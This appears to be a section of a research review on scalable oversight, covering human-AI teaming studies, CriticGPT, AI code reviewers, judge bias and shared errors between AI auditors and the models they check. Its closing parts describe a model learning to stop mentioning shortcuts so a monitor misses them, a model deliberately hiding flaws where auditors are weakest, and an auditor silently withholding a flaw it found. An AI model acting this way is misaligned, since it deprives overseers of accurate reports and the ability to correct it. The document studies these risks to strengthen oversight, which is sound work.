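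### Non-experts with an unreliable chatbot

Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could get correct answers from a model they had reason to distrust. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, which covers subjects from school to professional level. Another answered questions about 5,000-word stories, with five minutes for each question. Both groups could chat freely with an Anthropic model.

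| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote among people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model scored much higher than either people or the model alone. However, the results for each task come from only four people. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each group who, without any help, scored far above the others and above the model. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which a real supervisor would not.

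The group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but 19% of those answers were wrong.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, was a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Most of its training data came from bugs that people had planted:

1. A contractor edited a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written, and described it as if reporting it in a code review.
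2. The contractor checked the bug against an existing AI critic. If the critic caught it every time in three attempts, the contractor was supposed to make it harder.
3. The contractor compared several criticisms of the altered program. The ratings covered whether each one found the planted bug, missed anything serious, invented a problem or raised trivial points, and how good it was overall.
4. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall rankings. CriticGPT then learned to write criticisms that the reward model scored highly.

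One of the altered programs was supposed to make $n$ separate lists. The contractor changed the code to `[[]] * n`, which in Python makes $n$ references to a single list, so adding an item to one list appears to add it to all of them. The code looks tidy and runs without an error.

Planting bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. When there was no known bug, they often disagreed about which of two criticisms was better. Critics trained only on unaltered programs also did much worse.

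A critic can catch more bugs simply by making more claims, but it will also invent more. McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure to control this. The critic has to quote part of the program and comment on it. The procedure generates four versions, keeps the two that the reward model likes best, and extends each of them in four new ways. After four rounds it has 28 candidates, and it chooses the one with the highest value of

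$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

Suppose a short criticism scores 2.0 and quotes two passages, while a long one scores 1.4 and quotes five. With $\lambda = 0.1$ added per quoted passage, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the short one wins. With $\lambda = 0.3$, they are 2.6 and 2.9, so the long one wins. Raising $\lambda$ therefore catches more of the real bugs but also produces more invented ones, and it requires no retraining. The developers did not know which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT.

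### What people added to CriticGPT

OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. In a third arrangement, the contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could change them. Other contractors rated the results without knowing who had written them. The order was clear:

| | Serious bugs found | Invented bugs |
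|---|---|---|
| People alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| People with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | In between |
| CriticGPT alone | Many more than people | More than the combination |

People working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone because they deleted some of its comments. They often kept a comment unchanged or removed it, but less often added one of their own. CriticGPT therefore found most of the real bugs they caught, and people helped by removing invented ones. This works only if people can recognise an invented bug. If they can't follow the code, they may keep false comments and delete true ones.

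For bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of a person working alone 63% of the time. They preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those of a person working alone 60% of the time, so adding a person did not make CriticGPT's critiques noticeably more popular. For planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's more than 80% of the time.

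The 63% preference rate is weaker evidence than it seems. A rater can prefer a criticism that contains a false claim, and OpenAI had trained CriticGPT to write criticisms that such raters prefer. A person had also already caught each of the natural bugs, so the comparison left out bugs that people usually miss.

CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it objected to an answer, a second contractor who read the objection agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a substantial problem. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critic found such problems 6% of the time. Part of this gap is due to selection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to. Some contractors may also have believed objections they couldn't check.

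One less publicised experiment is the most relevant to oversight, because it was the developers' only direct test of whether the critic helped people reach the right verdict. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Comments from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to their accuracy, even though the critic caught many planted bugs in other experiments. The developers suspected that the task was too hard for the critic, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but had generated only one criticism of each solution.

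### Where the gains from teamwork may have come from

*Confirmation bias* suggests a less encouraging explanation for some of Bowman and colleagues' results, based on how people used the model in the original conversations. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

Longer conversations with the model did not go better, as they should have if people had succeeded by cross-examining it. The researchers think many participants instead answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this, since people probably also talk longer about harder questions.

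As a rough calculation of what the simple strategy could achieve, suppose people know 40% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, so they score 55% alone. If the model is right 66% of the time on every kind of question, people who copy it whenever they don't know the answer score $40\% + 60\% \times 66\%$, or about 80%. Without evaluating anything the model said, they would score higher than the 75% that Bowman and colleagues observed.

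In general, if people know a share $k$ of the answers and the model is right on a share $m$, the team's advantage over the model is

$$k + (1-k)m - m = k(1-m)$$

With $k$ at 40%, the advantage is about 14 percentage points when the model is right 66% of the time, and only 2 points when it is right 95%. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives the general condition for such gains, which is that people and AI make different errors and have some way to exploit the difference. This condition holds when the people know something the AI doesn't.

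This explanation does not fit the reading task, where nobody had time to read the stories and longer conversations did not lead to worse results. People often asked the model for a quotation that supported its answer and then searched for it in the story, which let them check the quotation without reading the other 5,000 words. The reading result may therefore be the better evidence for oversight, at least when a short passage is enough to check the answer.

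### When people could not rely on what they knew

The same researchers then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. Each question had two options, and the topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* details the smaller experiment, in which 192 people each answered four questions and could talk to GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answers were right on exactly three of the four.

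People scored 55% before the conversation and 71% afterwards. That is a real improvement, but accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. The published figures imply roughly this breakdown:

| | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person ended up right | 473 | 72 |
| Person ended up wrong | 103 | 120 |

People gained 72 correct answers and lost about 103 by not following the model. In 20 of the 72, GPT-3.5 had itself given the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had caught it contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. So some people could detect the model's mistakes, but they also saw mistakes where there were none.

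Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options, a very short form of debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, apparently because they deferred to it less. But the improvement from before to after the conversation did not differ significantly between the groups, so this is only weak evidence that debate helps.

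People had much more time in the main experiment. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer.

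People with the suggestions scored 73% and people without them scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After about 1,700 hours of research, the participants were no more accurate than if they had believed everything they read.

Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. They looked for information that contradicted the answer, found none, and took this as confirmation. One participant reasoned that the AI's answer had to be correct because nothing disputed it. But participants lacked the expertise to recognise many of the errors, so their unsuccessful search was not reliable evidence that the answer was right.

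For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A good critic would have named the suspected mistake instead of proposing topics to research. The researchers therefore say that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods such as a full debate.

They tested whether people with help did better than a policy of accepting every answer from the model, a demanding comparison that Saunders's and McAleese's main experiments did not make. The extended paper cites a review of 106 earlier experiments in which, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding people usually lowered its accuracy. Among the studies from 2022 and 2023, the review found no clear overall effect in either direction.

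### Judging a criticism of a criticism

Wen and colleagues, whose mathematics scores appeared earlier, also tried layers of criticism on other subjects.

When people wrote all the answers and criticisms themselves, the clearest benefit came on an English reading test. People scored 49% alone, 58% when comparing two other people's answers, 61% when they also saw criticisms of those answers, and 67% with a further layer of criticism. Their time per question fell from 18 to 14 minutes. A vote among seven people working separately scored 57%, so the improvement came from more than pooled effort.

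The benefit was less consistent when an AI model wrote the answers and criticisms:

| Test and AI model | Model alone | Person alone | Person sees answers | Also sees criticisms | Also sees criticisms of criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 46% | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 63% | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 52% | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
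| English, larger model | 66% | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

In three of the table's four rows, people did worse with the last layer than without it. Each test had only 64 questions, so the fall from 70% to 66% is a difference of three questions. The table is better evidence that people can improve on the answers of a model that outperforms them.

The test also left out questions that the model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. Removing the questions it always got wrong makes the supervisor's job easier, because for each remaining question the model sometimes produces a correct answer that people can choose.

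AI critics in the same study did much worse when neither of the two answers they were shown was correct. Qwen2.5-14B, a small Chinese model, gave the right answer 56% of the time when one of the two was right, but only 1% of the time when both were wrong. People may depend less on being shown a correct answer, but extra layers of criticism can't help much if the critics at every layer accept the same mistake.

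Giving several people the same criticism may also make their verdicts less independent. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's referees had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with only one paper can't show how often a shared critique makes verdicts more similar.

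### OpenAI's code reviewer in daily use

By December 2025, an AI reviewer was checking every code change that OpenAI's staff proposed in its internal repositories. Trębacz and colleagues favoured precision for this reviewer so that developers would keep paying attention to it. They favour recall when a reviewer helps train a model to write code, because no person has to read the flags and the reviewer can be oversensitive to catch more mistakes. Since the two roles need different settings, a good record in one does not establish that a reviewer is suited to the other.

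GPT-5 found many important bugs when it was given only the changed lines of code, but it also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of the reactions they left on comments were positive. These figures show that developers find the tool useful, but they are a poor measure of precision. A developer may ignore a correct comment because the problem is trivial, or make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer. The 80% covers only comments that somebody reacted to. Even the experienced engineers whom Trębacz and colleagues hired to evaluate comments struggled to judge those on code that was not their own.

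Neither figure measures the bugs that the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer approved changes later needed a bug fix, which is more relevant to missed bugs, but they give no number. Other things at OpenAI may have improved at the same time, including the models that wrote much of the code. OpenAI could test whether the reviewer caused the drop by withholding its comments from a random sample of low-risk changes and counting the bugs that turned up later.

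Such an experiment would also measure a side effect that already worries the developers. Some staff have begun to treat the AI reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe to release. If people read less carefully after a clean report, they could catch fewer bugs themselves, even if the reviewer catches plenty.

### How a show of diligence affects AI overseers

A person may also leave the judging to another AI, which often sees both the work and an account of how the first AI produced it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a convincing account makes an AI overseer less likely to notice mistakes. Five models judged restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Half the recommendations were right, and each of the others broke one requirement. For each wrong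 recommendation, the reviews on screen included one that exposed the problem.

The accounts ranged from nothing at all to eight steps of supposed checking, including a claim to have re-examined the requirement that a wrong recommendation broke. None of this fooled the overseers. They rejected over 99% of the wrong recommendations whether or not they saw an account. But the more detailed the account, the more often most of them rejected correct recommendations too:

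| AI overseer | False alarms with no account | False alarms with the fullest account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 30% |

For the two Claude models, the upward trend was too small to distinguish from chance.

Chen and colleagues analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separates an overseer's ability to tell good work from bad from its general readiness to reject. In terms of the overseer's recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

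$$d' = z(r) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(r) + z(f)\big)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An overseer that rejects 97.7% of flawed work and 50% of sound work has $z$-values of 2 and 0, so $d' = 2$ and $c = -1$. One that rejects 99.9% and 84% has values of about 3 and 1, so $d'$ is still 2 but $c$ is $-2$. The second overseer is no better at telling the two apart. It is just more suspicious.

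Averaged over the five models, the response criterion $c$ fell from −0.94 to −1.58 as the accounts became more detailed, while sensitivity $d'$ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Accuracy dropped from 80% to 70% because of extra suspicion, not a reduced ability to tell flawed recommendations from sound ones. Among 500 flawed and 500 sound recommendations, detailed accounts would catch about seven more errors and cause about 105 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least 15 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

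The reviews in these tests did not name the restaurant they described, and the models cited this in about 60% of their mistaken rejections. Adding the names cut false alarms sharply. Even then, the three susceptible models became more likely to reject recommendations as the accounts grew, and Qwen's false alarms rose from 25% to 65%. Qwen's stated confidence averaged 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it correctly accepted one, so it did not help identify the errors.

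The overseers may have caught nearly every error only because the evidence was in front of them. *Tampered ML* (2026) set a harder task, in which AI models compared two research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many flaws. They also favoured proposals with specific, open descriptions of their procedure, even when the flaw was in that description. Apparent diligence can therefore make an AI judge too harsh on one task and too lenient on another.

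Chen and colleagues did not test people. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers tended to trust them more when they found nothing wrong, so a long list of completed checks might reassure a human supervisor even though it made some AI overseers suspicious. Giving people the same recommendations and accounts would show whether it does, and with only 19 restaurant tasks, the experiment would cost little.

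## Whether catching human mistakes predicts catching AI mistakes

Many human mistakes come from fatigue or haste, and reviewers overlook them for the same reasons. An AI auditor can check every line of a tedious proof, which gives it an advantage in catching these mistakes. It may not have that advantage when it checks another AI's work. If the two models learned from similar data, the false assumption that led one to write a bad step may lead the other to accept it.

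An auditor can have high recall on human errors but much lower recall on AI errors. The gap depends on how much the auditor's mistakes overlap with those of the AI it is checking, which researchers can measure.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. If each is right on 90% of questions, chance alone makes both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. Two models that are right half the time match on only 50%. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

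$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means the models always succeed and fail together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. The distinction matters for oversight, because an auditor that reaches a different wrong answer will at least object. Their own measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), counts only matching answers. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so a model that leans 51% towards an answer does not count as the opposite of one that leans 49%. For questions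 with $m$ options,

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average over questions of } \sum_i p_1(i)\,p_2(i), \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

where $p_1(i)$ and $p_2(i)$ are the two models' probabilities for option $i$, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities they give to the right answer. The division by $m-1$ is there because two wrong answers coincide by chance one time in $m-1$. The final score comes from the same formula as before.

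To see how overlap affects an audit, suppose an AI author and an AI auditor each answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each gets 80 right. The auditor flags every answer that differs from its own.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 |
| Only the author wrong | 16 | 10 |
| Only the auditor wrong | 16 | 10 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7 | 4 |
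| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3 | 6 |
| CAPA score | 0 | 0.31 |
| Auditor's recall | 93% | 70% |
| Auditor's precision | 54% | 58% |

The auditor with shared mistakes misses more than four times as many errors, but its precision is slightly higher because it disagrees less often with correct answers. A developer who tracked only precision would think it was the better auditor. Real auditors do more than answer the question again, so these numbers are only illustrative.

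### Judges that favour models like themselves

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions from 14 fields. The judges marked each written answer right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to calculate how similar the models were.

AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge, though generally weaker for the larger ones.

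In one case, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, although that model got only 41% right on the multiple-choice version. It approved 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which got 51% right. If those accuracies also held for the written answers, 59% of the smaller Qwen model's answers were wrong and the judge rejected only 29%, so it caught at most 49% of that model's mistakes. The same calculation gives a maximum of 67% for Llama's mistakes.

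A judge that relies on its own knowledge will approve any wrong answer it would have given itself, so the bias can arise without loyalty. Developers therefore can't remove the bias just by choosing a judge with a different name.

An AI auditor's preference for familiar work can cause a similar problem on open-ended tasks, where there is no single right answer. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI judges favoured their own output. An auditor that tends to settle for its first idea is unlikely to criticise another AI for doing the same in a report. It may also be quicker to criticise work that a person wrote in an unfamiliar way, which would improve its record on human mistakes without making it better at supervising AI.

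Other AI judges generally approve too much. Agarwal cites an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which judges accepted 96% of valid outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If one item in ten is flawed, approval from such a judge lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 8%. Letting a minority of judges veto an output worked twice as well as combining the verdicts of 14 models. That makes sense if judges approve nearly everything, because an objection is then much more informative than an approval.

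### Whether the overlap grows as models improve

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Agarwal cites a separate study by Kim and colleagues that found the same trend. In that study, when two models were both wrong, they agreed about 60% of the time. On questions with four options, they would agree about 33% of the time by chance.

If this trend continues, AI auditors could improve on every test while becoming less useful as checks on one another. But part of the trend may come from faulty tests. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and two models make unrelated mistakes, each on 2% of questions. Both models will be marked wrong on nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, usually for giving the same correct answer. Their error consistency would be about 0.7, even though their real mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance.

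This effect grows with capability, because weak models make so many real mistakes that a few faulty questions hardly matter. FrontierMath's expert-written answer key shows that faulty questions can be common in difficult tests. The effect can't explain cases where people confirmed that both models were wrong, such as when the ten reviewers endorsed a false OpenSSL vulnerability. Goel's study also used judge models from 2024, and the overlap among today's strongest models could be much larger or smaller.

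### Auditors from different developers

If models from one company miss the same errors, an obvious remedy is to add a model from another company. Agarwal used one as the last reviewer in his search for software defects. It caught some errors that the first company's agents had approved, but accounted for only about 3% of all rejections. That figure understates its value, because it reviewed only candidates that had passed every earlier review. About 36 candidates passed this last review too, so it rejected roughly one in eight of those it reviewed.

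A new session of the first model might have caught some of the same errors, but Agarwal did not test this. He cites work by Song showing that a model reviews better in a new session than in the one where it did the work. So his results are good evidence for a separate final review, but weaker evidence that the reviewer must come from another company.

Goel's team found more direct evidence that differences between models are useful. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 datasets. The strong models improved more when they differed more from their weak supervisors, presumably because the supervisors' labels then contained more that the strong models hadn't already learned.

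Mixing different models can also make results worse. Another study that Agarwal cites found that repeated samples from a single model beat a mixture of different models by 6.6%. That study tested producing answers, not auditing them, but adding a weak auditor could likewise produce more false alarms than correctly identified errors.

Software engineers have tried a similar idea with human authors in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program in the hope that their bugs will differ. In later experiments, the teams' errors were correlated, which cast doubt on that hope. People who work separately can still make mistakes on the same confusing part of a problem, and models from different companies probably can too.

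### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI-written mathematics provides real AI mistakes to compare with these measurements. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 unsolved problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a single sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

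OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and a fix to one outdated reference, so some were much less serious than others. Leech and colleagues consider this number of repairs normal for frontier mathematics.

The 金融界 article does not identify who or what found the sign error. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, corrects errors when they are found and withdraws papers it can't repair. An outside mathematician, a member of staff or another AI model could have found this error, so the case isn't evidence for or against AI auditors. It does show that whatever checks OpenAI ran before the release missed a mistake that invalidated three papers.

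The 17 changed manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but one day is far too short to find the errors in 722 research papers. Of the 372 problems, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, which leaves about 216 without one. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." OpenAI had tried one of its models on ten research-level problems in February, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged then that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

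Errors can spread quickly through a release of this kind because the papers build on one another. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. As of 10 October, the 62-page solution depended on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. If each of the three papers had an independent 5% chance of a fatal error, the solution would have about a 14% chance of failing. Human mathematicians often build on theorems that other people have had years to check.

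The number of faulty proofs a model writes also matters. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Suppose the model writes 400 sound proofs and 1,000 faulty ones, and an AI auditor catches 95% of the faulty ones without rejecting any sound ones. OpenAI would then publish 450 proofs, of which 50, or 11%, would be wrong. If the model had written only 100 faulty proofs, the same auditor would have let through five, about 1% of the published proofs.

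The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed a similar gap in OpenAI's announcement of ten mathematical results that summer. The company said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but not how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. This matters little for results with a Lean proof, because Lean rejects faulty proofs no matter how many it checks. For the other results, readers need to know how many faulty proofs the auditor had to reject.

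### A reversed condition in a proof about games

A separate published audit found a reversed condition in an AI-generated proof about parallel repetition. This branch of theoretical computer science covers games in which two players who can't communicate answer a referee's questions. If the best strategy wins one round 75% of the time, researchers want to know how quickly the chance of winning every round falls when the players face many rounds at once. Multiplying 75% by itself doesn't settle this, because the players can coordinate their answers across rounds.

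A standard proof, in simplified form, selects rounds one at a time. Each new round must be one that the players lose with probability at least 10%, given that they have won all the rounds selected so far. Each selection therefore multiplies the chance of winning all the selected rounds by at most 0.9, so after 50 selections the chance is at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. If no such round remains, the players must win each of the other rounds more than 90% of the time, given those wins, which the rest of the proof shows is impossible.

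If the condition is reversed, the proof selects rounds that the players *win* with probability at least 10%. A round that they always win qualifies, but selecting it multiplies the chance by 1, so fifty such selections leave the chance unchanged and prove nothing.

The reversal breaks this step, but finding it doesn't establish whether changing that one condition would repair the whole proof.

A careful person could have made either of these mistakes. Signs and inequalities are easy to reverse, and FrontierMath's human-written problems reportedly had missing minus signs too.

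### Errors that survive the auditor

An auditor's recall also changes when people act on its reports. Suppose a long manuscript has 100 errors. The auditor has a 90% chance of catching each of 80 errors and only a 10% chance of catching each of the other 20. The author fixes everything it catches and runs it again:

| Run | Easy errors present | Hard errors present | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
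| First | 80 | 20 | 74 | 74% |
| Second | 8 | 18 | 9 | 35% |
| Third | 0.8 | 16.2 | 2.3 | 14% |

The manuscript has improved a great deal, but the auditor's recall has fallen from 74% to 14% even though the auditor hasn't changed. A journal that used the same auditor after the author's third run would learn very little from a clean report. This may partly explain why the MathArena study found fewer errors in recent papers.

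Unlike fixing a manuscript, training a model on the auditor's approval can add errors that are hard to catch, because it also rewards errors the auditor can't see.

Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model could learn to take fewer shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them. Say it takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks before the penalty and mentions 90 of them, and afterwards takes 80 and mentions 40. The number of mentioned shortcuts has fallen by more than half, which could look like a great improvement, but a monitor that relies on those mentions now misses 40 shortcuts instead of 10.

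The same concern applies to an AI auditor whose flags become part of training. Developers can protect some of its value by keeping a second auditor out of training and using it only to measure the result. This works best if the two auditors tend to miss different things, since otherwise training against the first also teaches the model to get past the second.

### Deliberate concealment

All of this can happen without the model intending to hide anything. A model that did intend to hide a flaw would be a harder problem, because it could choose the kind of flaw that the auditor is worst at finding. In the example of the manuscript with 100 errors, the relevant figure would then be the auditor's 10% recall on hard errors rather than its 74% average recall.

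Most known-error tests measure something close to the average detection rate. FLAWS is an exception because it excluded planted errors that a copy of the planting model could find. A model hiding a flaw on purpose might make it even harder to find than the errors that passed this filter, for instance if it could predict how a similar auditor would read its work.

The auditor could also notice a flaw and not report it. Similarity scores and known-error tests would do little to detect this, because they measure what an auditor does when it has no reason to stay silent. Developers would have to test for it separately, for example by giving the auditor a reason to stay silent about a flaw it has already shown it can find.

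### Why the skill may carry over anyway

Some evidence of a mistake holds no matter who made the mistake. An input that crashes a program does so whether a person or a model wrote the code, and anyone can see that a round the players always win satisfies the reversed condition without helping the proof. Blind spots that an auditor shares with the model it checks may keep it from finding such evidence, but they can't make valid evidence wrong. They are therefore a much bigger problem when the auditor reports no errors than when it flags one that people can check.

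AI auditors have also caught AI mistakes in practice. OSVerify did so in OpenAI's preprints and in Liu's AI-assisted proof. Earlier checks of Liu's proof had missed the error, although they used a newer OpenAI model than OSVerify did. So an older model can sometimes find an error that a newer one from the same company missed, if developers build a better procedure around it.

One reason may be that many AI errors are slips rather than misconceptions. A model that drops a minus sign once in a thousand steps will probably get that step right when it rereads it, so even a copy of the same model can catch the error. If the model misunderstands a theorem, though, it will probably do so on every reading. Developers could distinguish slips from misconceptions by asking the model that made the error to redo the faulty step 20 times in new sessions. If it makes the same mistake 18 times, they should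 not expect a similar auditor to notice.

Auditors may also improve faster than the work they check. A company can run this year's best model on last year's code, and the larger judges in Goel's study were less biased towards similar models. But a company developing its most capable model has no stronger model to audit it with. It has to rely on an older model, a competitor's model, or another copy of the same model. Errors that only a later auditor can find may cause damage before that auditor exists.

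The AI errors found so far look encouragingly ordinary, but they may not be representative. Bowkis and colleagues expect some AI errors not to resemble human mistakes at all, and both people and auditors trained on human writing would probably miss those. A sign error in a withdrawn paper is good evidence that models make ordinary slips, but we can't infer from it what share of their mistakes are ordinary, because stranger ones would be less likely to lead to a withdrawal.
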